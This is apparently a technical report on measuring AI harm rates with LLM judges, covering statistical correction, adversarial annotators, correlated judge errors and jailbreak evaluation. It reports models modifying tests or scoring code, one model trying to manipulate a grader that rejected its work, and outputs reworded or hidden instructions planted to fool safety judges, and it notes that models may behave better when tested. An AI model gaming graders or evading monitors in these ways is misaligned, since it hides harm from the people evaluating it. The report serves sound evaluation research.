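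The savings can be even smaller for comparisons. Li simulated audits in which a tester draws a random set of tasks and gets trusted results for both versions on each task. With 80 tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval for the difference from 14.9 to 14.2 points, or about 5%. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-agent attempts, it narrowed the interval by 13%.

The saving is small partly because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ reveal which version is better, and the judges were less accurate on those. Under simplifying assumptions, including non-differential error, Li shows that

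gain for the comparison = gain for one version × (1 − r)/(1 − s),

where "gain" means the extra value that the judge adds to each trusted label. Here r is the correlation between the two versions' true results on the same task, and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. On SWE-bench, r was about 0.6. The judges added 13% to the value of a trusted label for a single version's success rate, but only 8% for a comparison.

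Suppose the tester in the running example wants to confirm that the harm rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, using separate random samples of 10,000 judged responses from each model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,250 trusted labels per model with the best PPI++ weights, or about 2,300 without the judge. These figures assume a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on both models. If the judge makes more errors on the new model's outputs, the estimate stays unbiased, but the tester needs more trusted labels.

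## What if someone or something exploits the labelling?

A dishonest annotator can corrupt only the labels they have access to, so a tester may be able to justify an upper limit ε on the share of corrupted labels. A weakness in the judge has no such limit, because it can hide every harmful output a model produces. Contamination bounds and corrections based on old error rates both fail in that case. A random audit of the model's current outputs still gives an unbiased estimate if the trusted labels are sound, but the judge then saves little labelling work.

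### When only some labels are within reach

Suppose 50 annotators label 200 responses each and one of them is dishonest. That person controls 2% of the 10,000 labels, which is twice the true harm rate in the running example. If the tester assigns responses at random, the dishonest annotator receives only about two of the 100 harmful ones. Marking both as harmless lowers the measured rate by 0.02 percentage points, but false flags could raise it by almost 2 points. This case matches Huber contamination, in which the attacker can't choose which items to corrupt. If annotators can choose their own tasks, or if someone can edit the finished file, 200 false labels are enough to hide all 100 harmful responses. Random assignment is therefore an easy and effective protection against hidden harm.

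The tester still needs evidence that few annotators are unreliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Most of the problems came from inattention rather than dishonesty. Even so, if 56% of labels were bad, no robust estimator could give a guarantee.

Platform approval ratings don't reliably screen out bad annotators. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, describes several prolific annotators who labelled posts without reading them. It says the usual filters, such as an approval rating of at least 98%, miss these workers because many clients avoid rejecting bad work for fear of hostile reviews. The researchers instead removed anyone who agreed with the majority of seven other annotators less than 25% of the time. When harm is rare, that check would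 miss the annotator who matters most, someone who marks everything harmless, because they would agree with an honest majority on about 99% of responses. The tester has to mix known harmful responses into the queue to catch that person.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a few trusted checks can limit the influence of adversarial raters when high-quality items are common and some poor ones are acceptable. A manager checks some items personally in order to collect almost all the high-quality ones, and the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is 1/(βt²), where β is the share of high-quality items in the dataset and t is the share of poor items the manager will accept in the collection. In a safety test, the high-quality items are the harmless responses, and t has to be well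 below the harm rate. With t = 0.1%, the formula gives about a million checks, a hundred times the size of the whole test.

Research on corrupted training data also assumes a bounded adversary. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) allows the adversary to change any labels it chooses, up to a share ε that is below one half, and suggests that this model fits crowdsourced labels that nobody can audit. These labels are the hardest case for estimating a harm rate, because the tester has no evidence for any particular value of ε.

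### When the weakness is in the judge

Suppose nobody tampers with the labels, but a new model's harms are harder to detect, so the judge's TPR falls from 90% to 45%. As in the earlier comparison of two models, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of about 0.49% when the true harm rate is 1%. If the judge misses every harm, the corrected estimate is about zero.

The same weakness can hide any amount of harm. A model that is harmful 20% of the time would be flagged only 0.8% of the time if the judge missed every harm. By contrast, an insider who could change 1% of otherwise correct labels could lower that model's measured rate only from 20% to 19%.

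Choosing a small ε here is circular. Hiding all the harm requires mislabelling every harmful output, which is a share θ of all outputs. A tester who assumes that at most 1% of labels are wrong has therefore assumed that at most 1% of outputs are hidden harms, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the judge misses harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model must answer 299 prompts without a harmful response to be certified, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. The harm rate here is the share of responses that the scoring rule in use marks as harmful. If the judge catches only 45% of harms and raises no false alarms, a model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 26% chance of passing.

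Models have already tried to influence their scores. In a 2025 article on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, cites evaluations by the organisation METR in which models modified the tests or the scoring code. According to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model tried to manipulate an AI grader that had rejected its work on a coding task. These cases concern scores for completing tasks, so they don't show how often models try to mislead harm judges. NIST adds that a measurement is invalid whenever a result departs from the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. Similarly, a harmful output that the judge misses distorts the estimated harm rate just as much whether or not the model meant to mislead the judge.

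### Selection without intent

As in the repeated requests of Angell and colleagues, a judge's false alarms build up when someone searches through many outputs. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to the same request, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Many tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the attempts. Such a test could report an *attack success rate* of 63% for a model that never produced anything harmful. The rate would be lower if the false alarms were concentrated on a few requests. In the extreme case, the judge flags every answer to 1% of the requests and no others, and the reported rate is 1%. The tester therefore can't determine the size of the distortion from the average false positive rate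 alone.

Making more attempts per request can raise the reported success rate even with a perfect judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study had sampled 392 responses per request for the first method and one for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly varied. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. They note that complying with many of these supposedly harmful requests would break no reasonable policy.

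Kaur proves that a search provides no evidence if it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models. Long searches with an imperfect judge succeed almost equally often against both. The table compares a model that is never harmful with one whose harm rate is 1%, using the judge from the running example and assuming the judge's errors are independent.

| Attempts | Chance of any flag, harmless model | Chance of any flag, 1% harm rate | Ratio |
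|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.89% | 1.89 |
| 100 | 63% | 85% | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

The ratio is the factor by which a flag should raise the tester's odds that the model is the harmful one. After 1,000 attempts, knowing only that the judge flagged something doesn't help the tester tell the two models apart. The number of flags still does, since the harmless model would get about 10 and the harmful one about 19, so testers should record every attempt. Better still, they can read the flagged outputs, because one confirmed harm proves that the model can produce it.

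Developers can also select in the opposite direction, by keeping only the responses that the judge passes. Suppose a product blocks every response that the judge flags, and a tester then measures the remaining responses with the same judge. If the judge always gives the same response the same label, the measured harm rate is zero. But in the running example, about 0.10% of the remaining responses are harmful, because the judge missed a tenth of the harmful ones.

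Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions with the same true harm rate of 1%, tests each on 10,000 responses and releases the one with the fewest flags. Its flagged share will average about 1.64% instead of 1.89% through luck alone. Retesting it on new responses removes the effect of luck. But if that version had the fewest flags because its harmful outputs are harder to recognise, the same judge will give it a low rate in every test.

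### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

The largest recent human audit covers outputs produced under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, on four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches for jailbreaks. A judge from the StrongREJECT project screened the outputs, and people then gave 6,642 of the flagged ones a score from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the yes-or-no labels.

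Of the 6,642 outputs in this sample that the screening judge flagged, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, so the other 78% of its flags were false. The paper swaps the two percentages and gives 78% for the harmful outputs.

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. They report the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the combination of model and attack. For direct requests, HarmBench's own judge correctly labelled 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Changing the threshold for a flag would not have helped much. For Llama's outputs, the scores of a judge called JailJudge ranked a random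 harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, a search that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. Human ratings of harm also did not rise consistently as the searches progressed, which suggests that some of the searches' apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes.

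The coin-flip result comes partly from how the researchers chose the outputs. A second judge that always agreed with the screening judge would flag every output in the balanced subset and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary outputs. The judge in the running example labels 98.9% of all responses correctly, but only 48% of the ones it flags. The audit labels only flagged outputs, which leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so it measures accuracy on hard cases.

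It also leaves missed harms unmeasured, because nobody labelled the outputs that the screening judge had passed. The corrected success rates have the same gap, since

flagged share × share of flags that are correct = TPR × θ.

In the running example, this correction gives 0.90% instead of 1%. If the TPR falls to 45%, the correction gives 0.45%. It removes false alarms but can't add back the harms that the judge never flagged.

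Schwinn and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to collect several flagged outputs for each request before counting it as a success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags include at least one real harm 91% of the time. However, a judge that repeats the same mistake can easily produce ten false flags. The second remedy is to test only the 41 requests that judges label most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes which harm rate the test measures, and a model may be most harmful on those requests.

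### How much can presentation change a verdict?

Three studies changed how outputs were presented without changing how harmful they were. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 outputs, half of them harmful. They rewrote the outputs in three ordinary styles, and a person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, they manipulated the outputs to mislead the judges. The table gives the share of harmful outputs each judge missed under the worst of the three styles and under the worst of three manipulations.

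| Judge | Original outputs | Worst style | Worst manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original outputs but the least reliable under manipulation, when it labelled everything harmless and so had a Youden's J of zero. HarmBench's judge held up better in the table, but a stronger version of one manipulation raised its miss rate to 94%. There were only 50 harmful outputs, so each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points. Small differences in the table could easily be chance, but the largest are far too big for chance to explain.

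Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which of two answers is safer, using 2,303 pairs of answers. In one experiment, the two answers were nearly identical and differed only in a feature unrelated to safety, so the right verdict was a tie. One such feature skewed a judge's preferences by up to 98%. A more realistic experiment compared answers from different models and added the same feature to all of one model's answers. This shifted that model's win rate by much less, at most 15 percentage points, probably because most pairs also differed in ways that mattered. Swapping the order of the answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Judges that agreed more often with people were not reliably more robust, so a good score on ordinary trusted labels doesn't rule out this weakness.

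The most recent of these studies, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), tested yes-or-no judgements on 596 HarmBench outputs, each labelled by three people. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three small chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Gao then took the harmful outputs that each judge had caught and altered their presentation in four ways. At least one alteration reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of these outputs for the chat models, but on only 3% for the classifier. However, an attacker with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts (70%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 86%).

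If the judge in the running example missed 57% of the harms it now catches, its TPR would fall to about 39% and the corrected harm rate to 0.42%. The 57% is the low end of Gao's range for chat models. The two higher rates, 83% and 100%, come from only 47 and 16 outputs, and Gao did not tune the judges' instructions.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct, measured on the same data. Using the same data is essential because this share depends on the harm rate. In Gao's set, about 45% of outputs were harmful and 83.5% of flags were correct, and the figures imply a false positive rate of about 16%. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, the same classifier would flag about 17% of outputs, and only about 6% of those flags would be correct. Multiplying by 83.5% would give an estimated harm rate of 14%.

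Stronger judges may resist some of this. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of hiding instructions in a document for the AI model that grades it. gentic.news, in *Frontier AI Models Resist Prompt Injection Attacks in Grading, New Study Finds*, describes tests on CVs, cover letters and academic papers in which such instructions swayed older or smaller models, while most frontier models resisted. This is encouraging for testers who use the newest judges, but a judge that ignores an explicit instruction can still respond to tone or style, and grading a CV is a different task from recognising harm.

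### What a random audit still guarantees

Contamination bounds remain valid when the tester can say who could change labels and how many labels they could change. The tester can support this limit with assignment records and access logs, but not with a judge's error rate on an earlier model.

PPI needs no such limit. It tolerates any bias in the judge, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes, so it can handle a judge that misses every harm. PPI still requires a random audit of the current model's outputs, and it now also requires that the model be unable to tell which outputs will get trusted labels.

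The judge's labels add less precision as the judge misses more harmful cases. With 10,000 judge labels, 500 trusted labels and the best weight, the standard error of PPI++ rises from 0.34 to 0.42 percentage points when the judge's TPR halves. If the judge misses every harmful case, the standard error is 0.44 points, the same as with trusted labels alone.

An audit can also reveal the weakness. Suppose five of the 500 trusted outputs are harmful. A judge with a TPR of 90% would miss three or more of them only 0.9% of the time, whereas a judge with a TPR of 45% would do so 59% of the time. Three or more misses would therefore be a strong warning that the judge's TPR is below 90%, but fewer would be only weak reassurance. The audit must include unflagged outputs. If the judge missed every harm in the running example, a tester who checked only flagged outputs would find 99 false alarms and no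 harm.

The trusted labels then become the most valuable target. Changing five of the 500 from harmful to harmless lowers the PPI estimate by one percentage point, enough to reduce an estimate of 1% to zero. Someone who could alter only the judge's labels would have to change 100 of them for the same effect. A tester therefore has to control access to the trusted labels more tightly than to anything else in the evaluation.

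Honest annotators can make the same mistakes as the judge. In Gao's study, two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts, and all 80 outputs were still harmful. The annotators had disagreed on five, and in two of those the altered presentation had misled one of them as well.

Labels recorded as human may come from a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers generated by language models. Writing style was one of the two most common clues, but a yes-or-no label has no writing style to check. If annotators pass the outputs to a language model with the same weakness as the judge, the audit labels will closely match the judge's and miss the same harms.

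Even a perfect audit measures only the outputs in the test. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, PPI will correctly estimate a harm rate that doesn't apply to ordinary use.

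## Can more annotators replace trusted labels?

More annotators can replace trusted labels only if their errors are independent. Independent annotators make mistakes on different outputs, so a majority vote can correct them, and a tester can even estimate each annotator's error rates. If annotators share a blind spot, they agree on the wrong answer, and those estimates overstate their accuracy. Language models share many errors, so a large panel of them is often little better than one good judge.

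### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators each label 80% of outputs correctly, whether the outputs are harmful or harmless, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the annotators all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, like each of them alone.

An accuracy of 89.6% is still far too low for rare harms. At a true harm rate of 1%, this majority would flag 11.2% of outputs. Bringing the majority's FPR below 0.1% takes 21 independent annotators of the same quality. More accurate judges do much better. With three independent copies of the judge in the running example, the majority has a TPR of 97.2% and an FPR of 0.03%. It flags 1.00% of outputs, almost exactly the true rate, without using any trusted labels. If the three judges share every error, the majority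 flags 1.89%, the same as a single judge.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates, even when nobody knows the true labels. They applied the method to errors in patient records.

With yes-or-no labels, the Dawid–Skene model has one harm rate θ, and a TPR and an FPR for each annotator. It assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether an output is harmful, one annotator's error tells us nothing about another's. If annotators 1 and 2 flag an output and annotator 3 does not, the probability of those labels is

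θ × TPR₁ × TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₃) + (1 − θ) × FPR₁ × FPR₂ × (1 − FPR₃).

The user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, derives the general formula the same way, by adding up the probabilities for each possible true label. Multiplying these sums across all outputs gives the probability of the whole dataset, and the estimates are the values that maximize it.

Agreement reveals accuracy because, under conditional independence, annotators agree beyond chance only to the extent that they all respond to harm. The covariance between the labels of annotators i and j, which measures this extra agreement, is

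θ(1 − θ) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ.

An annotator who agrees unusually often with each of the others must therefore have a high J. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of labels. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely, which is just enough to determine the harm rate and the six error rates. Swapping the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" would fit the data equally well, so the tester also has to assume that the annotators do better than chance.

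The usual fitting method is *expectation-maximisation* (EM):

1. Give each output a rough probability of being harmful, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were true labels. Their average is the new estimate of θ. An annotator's TPR is the sum of the probabilities for the outputs that the annotator flagged, divided by the sum for all outputs. The FPR uses the probabilities of being harmless in the same way.
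3. Recalculate each output's probability of being harmful from the new rates, using Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If the harm rate is 1% and three independent copies of the running example's judge label each output, step 3 gives a 0.9% probability that an output is harmful when only one judge flags it, 89% when two do and 99.99% when all three do.

EM can converge to a local optimum. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) avoid this by splitting the annotators into three groups and using the agreement between the groups' average labels to find a starting point. They prove that one round of EM from there achieves the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. Their version assumes that all classes are equally likely, which is a poor choice for rare harms. Under that assumption, a flag from only one of the three judges in the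 example would imply a 48% chance of harm instead of 0.9%.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the Dawid–Skene method's error rate is exponentially small when the model is correct. They also warn that the method, unlike majority voting, is sensitive to a wrong model.

### When annotators share a blind spot

Suppose that 40% of harmful outputs are subtle in a way that all three judges always miss. On the other 60%, each judge has a TPR of 90% and errs independently, so its overall TPR is 54%. No judge flags the subtle harms, so the Dawid–Skene model counts them as harmless. If the true harm rate is 1%, its estimates are about 0.6% for the harm rate and 90% for each judge's TPR. Adding a hundred judges that also miss the subtle harms would not correct these estimates.

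Shared false alarms raise the estimate instead. If 5% of responses are refusals that repeat the harmful request, and all three judges flag them, the estimated harm rate is about 6%. In the extreme case where the judges always give identical labels, the best fit is that every judge is perfect and the harm rate is the flagged share, 1.89%.

Published data on toxic text show how large the error can be. Chen and colleagues, whose limits on a judge's error rates gave the earlier interval for θ, report labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 responses. Experts had judged 65% of these responses toxic. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, but if their errors had been independent, they would have all missed only 4.5%. They also all wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, compared with 0.3% expected under independence. The table below gives the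 solution of the Dawid–Skene equations for the published frequencies of the eight label patterns.

| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4, TPR and FPR | 97% and 13% | 80% and 13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TPR and FPR | 87% and 8% | 66% and 15% |
| Claude-2, TPR and FPR | 43% and 11% | 35% and 14% |

Sampling error in the first estimate is only about 3 points. That estimate is barely better than the 48% that majority vote gives, and worse than the 56% that GPT-4 flags by itself. Yet the fitted model reproduces all eight frequencies, so the problem can't be detected from the labels alone. With more judges, some kinds of dependence would make the model fit visibly poorly, but a harm that every judge always misses would still be counted as harmless.

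### Asking the same judge again

Some testers run one judge several times on each output instead of using several judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight models, which judged whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for 52,500 judgments in total.

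If c is the correlation between repeated ratings of items with the same true label, N ratings carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent ones. On the 150 items with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, c was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Even at the lowest of these correlations, no number of repetitions would be worth more than two independent ratings.

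In 42 settings, Zhang and Martinez then estimated error rates without trusted labels, using a model that treats repeated ratings as independent. The 95% intervals for the FPR never contained the value calculated from human labels, and the model underestimated the judge's total error every time. Most items received nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" ratings, and the model counts such consistency as evidence of accuracy.

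Their alternative, a *beta-binomial* model, gives each item its own probability of a "yes" and estimates the correlation along with the error rates. It generally needs at least five ratings per item. On the balanced items, its 95% intervals for the share of right answers and for the FPR contained the true values about 90% of the time, but the FPR intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average. In simulations with ten ratings per item and a correlation of 0.9, the estimated share was still about 8 points too high, no better than with a single rating.

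A few trusted labels helped much more. Where the judge did better than chance, revealing the true labels of 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share from 12 percentage points to 3. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that this result overstates the benefit, because they chose the revealed items so that right and wrong answers appeared in nearly the same proportions as in the full sample. The true shares were also far above most harm rates, at 24% and 49%.

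### What can several judges establish without independence?

Chen and colleagues prove that, without outside limits on the judges' errors, every harm rate from 0 to 100% remains possible no matter how many judges are added. This is true even if we assume that harmful outputs receive at least as many flags as harmless ones.

When the tester can set limits on each judge's TPR and FPR, each judge gives an interval, and the harm rate must lie in all of them. This holds however strongly the judges' errors depend on one another. In the running example, a TPR of at least 90% and an FPR of at most 1% gave an interval from 0.90% to 2.10%. Suppose a second judge has a TPR of at least 60% and an FPR of at most 0.1%, and flags 0.70% of outputs. Its interval runs from 0.60% to 1.17%, so the harm rate must be between 0.90% and 1.17%. The second judge misses many more harms, but it narrows the range because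 it raises so few false alarms, whereas a copy of the first judge would only give the same interval again.

On the toxicity data, the measured error rates of the three models put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. GPT-4 alone gives the same interval, so adding the two weaker models did not narrow it. Keeping only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, widens the interval to 34.8%–73.1%. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured error rates gives an interval of 46.8%–74.4%.

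Those error rates came from 1,000 expert labels, which would be enough on their own to estimate the toxic share to within about 3 percentage points. The bounds are therefore most useful when the trusted labels come from a different dataset and the tester has good reason to think the limits on the error rates still hold.

Trusted checks can also turn agreement among judges into bounds on the harm rate. If all the judges flag the same 0.8% of outputs, and at least 95% of those are harmful, the harm rate is at least 0.76%. An upper bound requires checking outputs that no judge flags. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of these are harmful takes about 3,000 trusted labels on a random sample of them, with no harm found.

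*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) gives a general way to calculate such bounds. The unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of true label and observed labels. The observed frequencies and the tester's assumptions restrict those probabilities, and a linear program finds the lowest and highest harm rates that satisfy the restrictions. For example, if judges sometimes miss harms but never raise false alarms, the harm rate must be at least the share of outputs that at least one judge flags. A tester can see how much each assumption affects the bounds by removing it and solving the program again.

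### When most annotators may be dishonest

A dishonest majority defeats majority vote and any other method that relies on agreement between annotators. The dishonest annotators can copy the behaviour of the honest ones but shuffle the items, so that both groups look equally consistent. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that only the manager's own ratings can then distinguish the groups.

Their theorem, which appeared earlier as a limit on the influence of bad raters, covers this case. The manager again supplies about 1/(βt²) ratings, where β is now the share of items to collect and t the acceptable loss of average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a share 1 − ε of the annotators is reliable, each annotator must also rate about

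1/(β(1 − ε)³t⁴)

randomly assigned items, again leaving out constants and logarithms. With at least 99% probability, the method then returns a collection whose average quality is within t of the best possible collection of that size.

The reliable annotators must make independent errors and rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager, though some can be harsher than others. The dishonest annotators can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The manager rates items only after everyone else has finished, so nobody can adapt to the manager's ratings.

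The method depends on the reliable annotators forming one large group with similar opinions. There can be at most 1/(1 − ε) separate groups of that size, so a few trusted ratings are enough to find a good one. Two annotators rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table with only a few patterns of opinion. It also limits how many items each annotator can rate highly. Without this limit, a spammer who gives half the items the highest rating would have more influence than an honest annotator who rates only a few highly.

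The manager needs far fewer trusted ratings than annotator ratings. Suppose 60% of annotators are dishonest and the manager wants the best half of the items, with t = 0.1. The formulas give 200 trusted ratings, but more than 300,000 ratings from each annotator. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the annotator requirement is probably higher than necessary, while the trusted-rating requirement is close to the minimum.

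The method recovers a set of good items, not a harm rate. To estimate the rate, the manager could replace the judge's flags with the crowd's ratings in the earlier design that checked flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates.

Meister (2017), in *A Data Prism*, shows that even a tiny honest minority can be enough when the labels are yes or no. Each annotator labels r items, and the reliable ones err independently with probability p below one half. A fixed number of trusted labels then lets the tester recover all but a chosen small share of the true labels, as long as the share of reliable annotators exceeds

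1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

With ten labels each and p = 20%, that is about 0.9%. For a rare harm, though, the share of labels the method may get wrong must be well below the harm rate, or the errors could include every harmful output.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) studies how to train a classifier on labels from a crowd whose majority may be adversarial. It connects the problem to *list-decodable learning*, in which an algorithm produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Trusted labels can then identify that answer. For example, if one group of annotators flags 100 responses and another flags none, checking a few of the disputed responses shows which group to believe, but it can't reveal a harm that both groups missed.

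### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This measure doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no harm labels, because two judges that are both wrong always agree. The important measure for those labels is how often judges are wrong on the same outputs.

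*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. The main test had 1,000 items, each asking how one sentence relates to another, with the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for repeated ratings, the nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

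Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.67 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between the judges to 0.46.

On the main test, the more sophisticated Dawid–Skene voting method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than majority vote. The best single judge matched the panel on that test and beat it by up to 6.5 points on Kohli's other tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model was 90.5% accurate. A tester still needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best.

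The table shows what a correlation of 0.4 would mean for judges like the one in the running example, assuming the beta-binomial model for their errors and a true harm rate of 1%. The last column gives the largest number of ordinary trusted labels that each trusted label can replace when the tester uses PPI++ to combine it with the panel's majority vote.

| Panel | TPR of the majority | FPR of the majority | Flagged share | Value of each trusted label |
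|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, independent errors | 97.2% | 0.03% | 1.00% | 17 |
| Three judges, correlation 0.4 | 91.9% | 0.75% | 1.66% | 2.0 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.4 | 94% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| One judge, or perfectly shared errors | 90% | 1% | 1.89% | 1.7 |

At this correlation, adding two more judges barely improves on using one. But Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation between rare false alarms could be quite different.

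Averaging the judges' scores instead of counting votes has the same limitation. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Random noise in their average still falls to 29% of one evaluator's, so the average looks much more precise than a single evaluator's score but is almost as biased.

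There is only weak evidence for the common remedy of choosing judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, mainly by training simple classifiers (*probes*) on the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

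Diversity could matter more for rare harms. Applied to harm labels, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use becomes

share of harmless outputs that both judges flag = FPR₁FPR₂ + c√[FPR₁(1 − FPR₁)FPR₂(1 − FPR₂)].

If two judges each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of harmless outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will flag 0.37%, and at a correlation of 0.26, both will flag 0.27%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a quarter of the shared false alarms, because nearly all of them come from the correlation, but it still leaves 27 times as many as independent errors would produce.

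Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without trusted labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Using the models' written answers, adjusted for a tendency to say yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as judges with a real blind spot would.

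The context a tester gives judges can also make them more correlated. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six open-weight models labelled items from six safety datasets, first alone and then after a message from a supposed peer. When the message contained the wrong label, the panel's majority flagged every harmless item, compared with 43% when the peer was silent. Testers should keep judges from seeing one another's verdicts and measure a panel's error rates with the context it will have in use.

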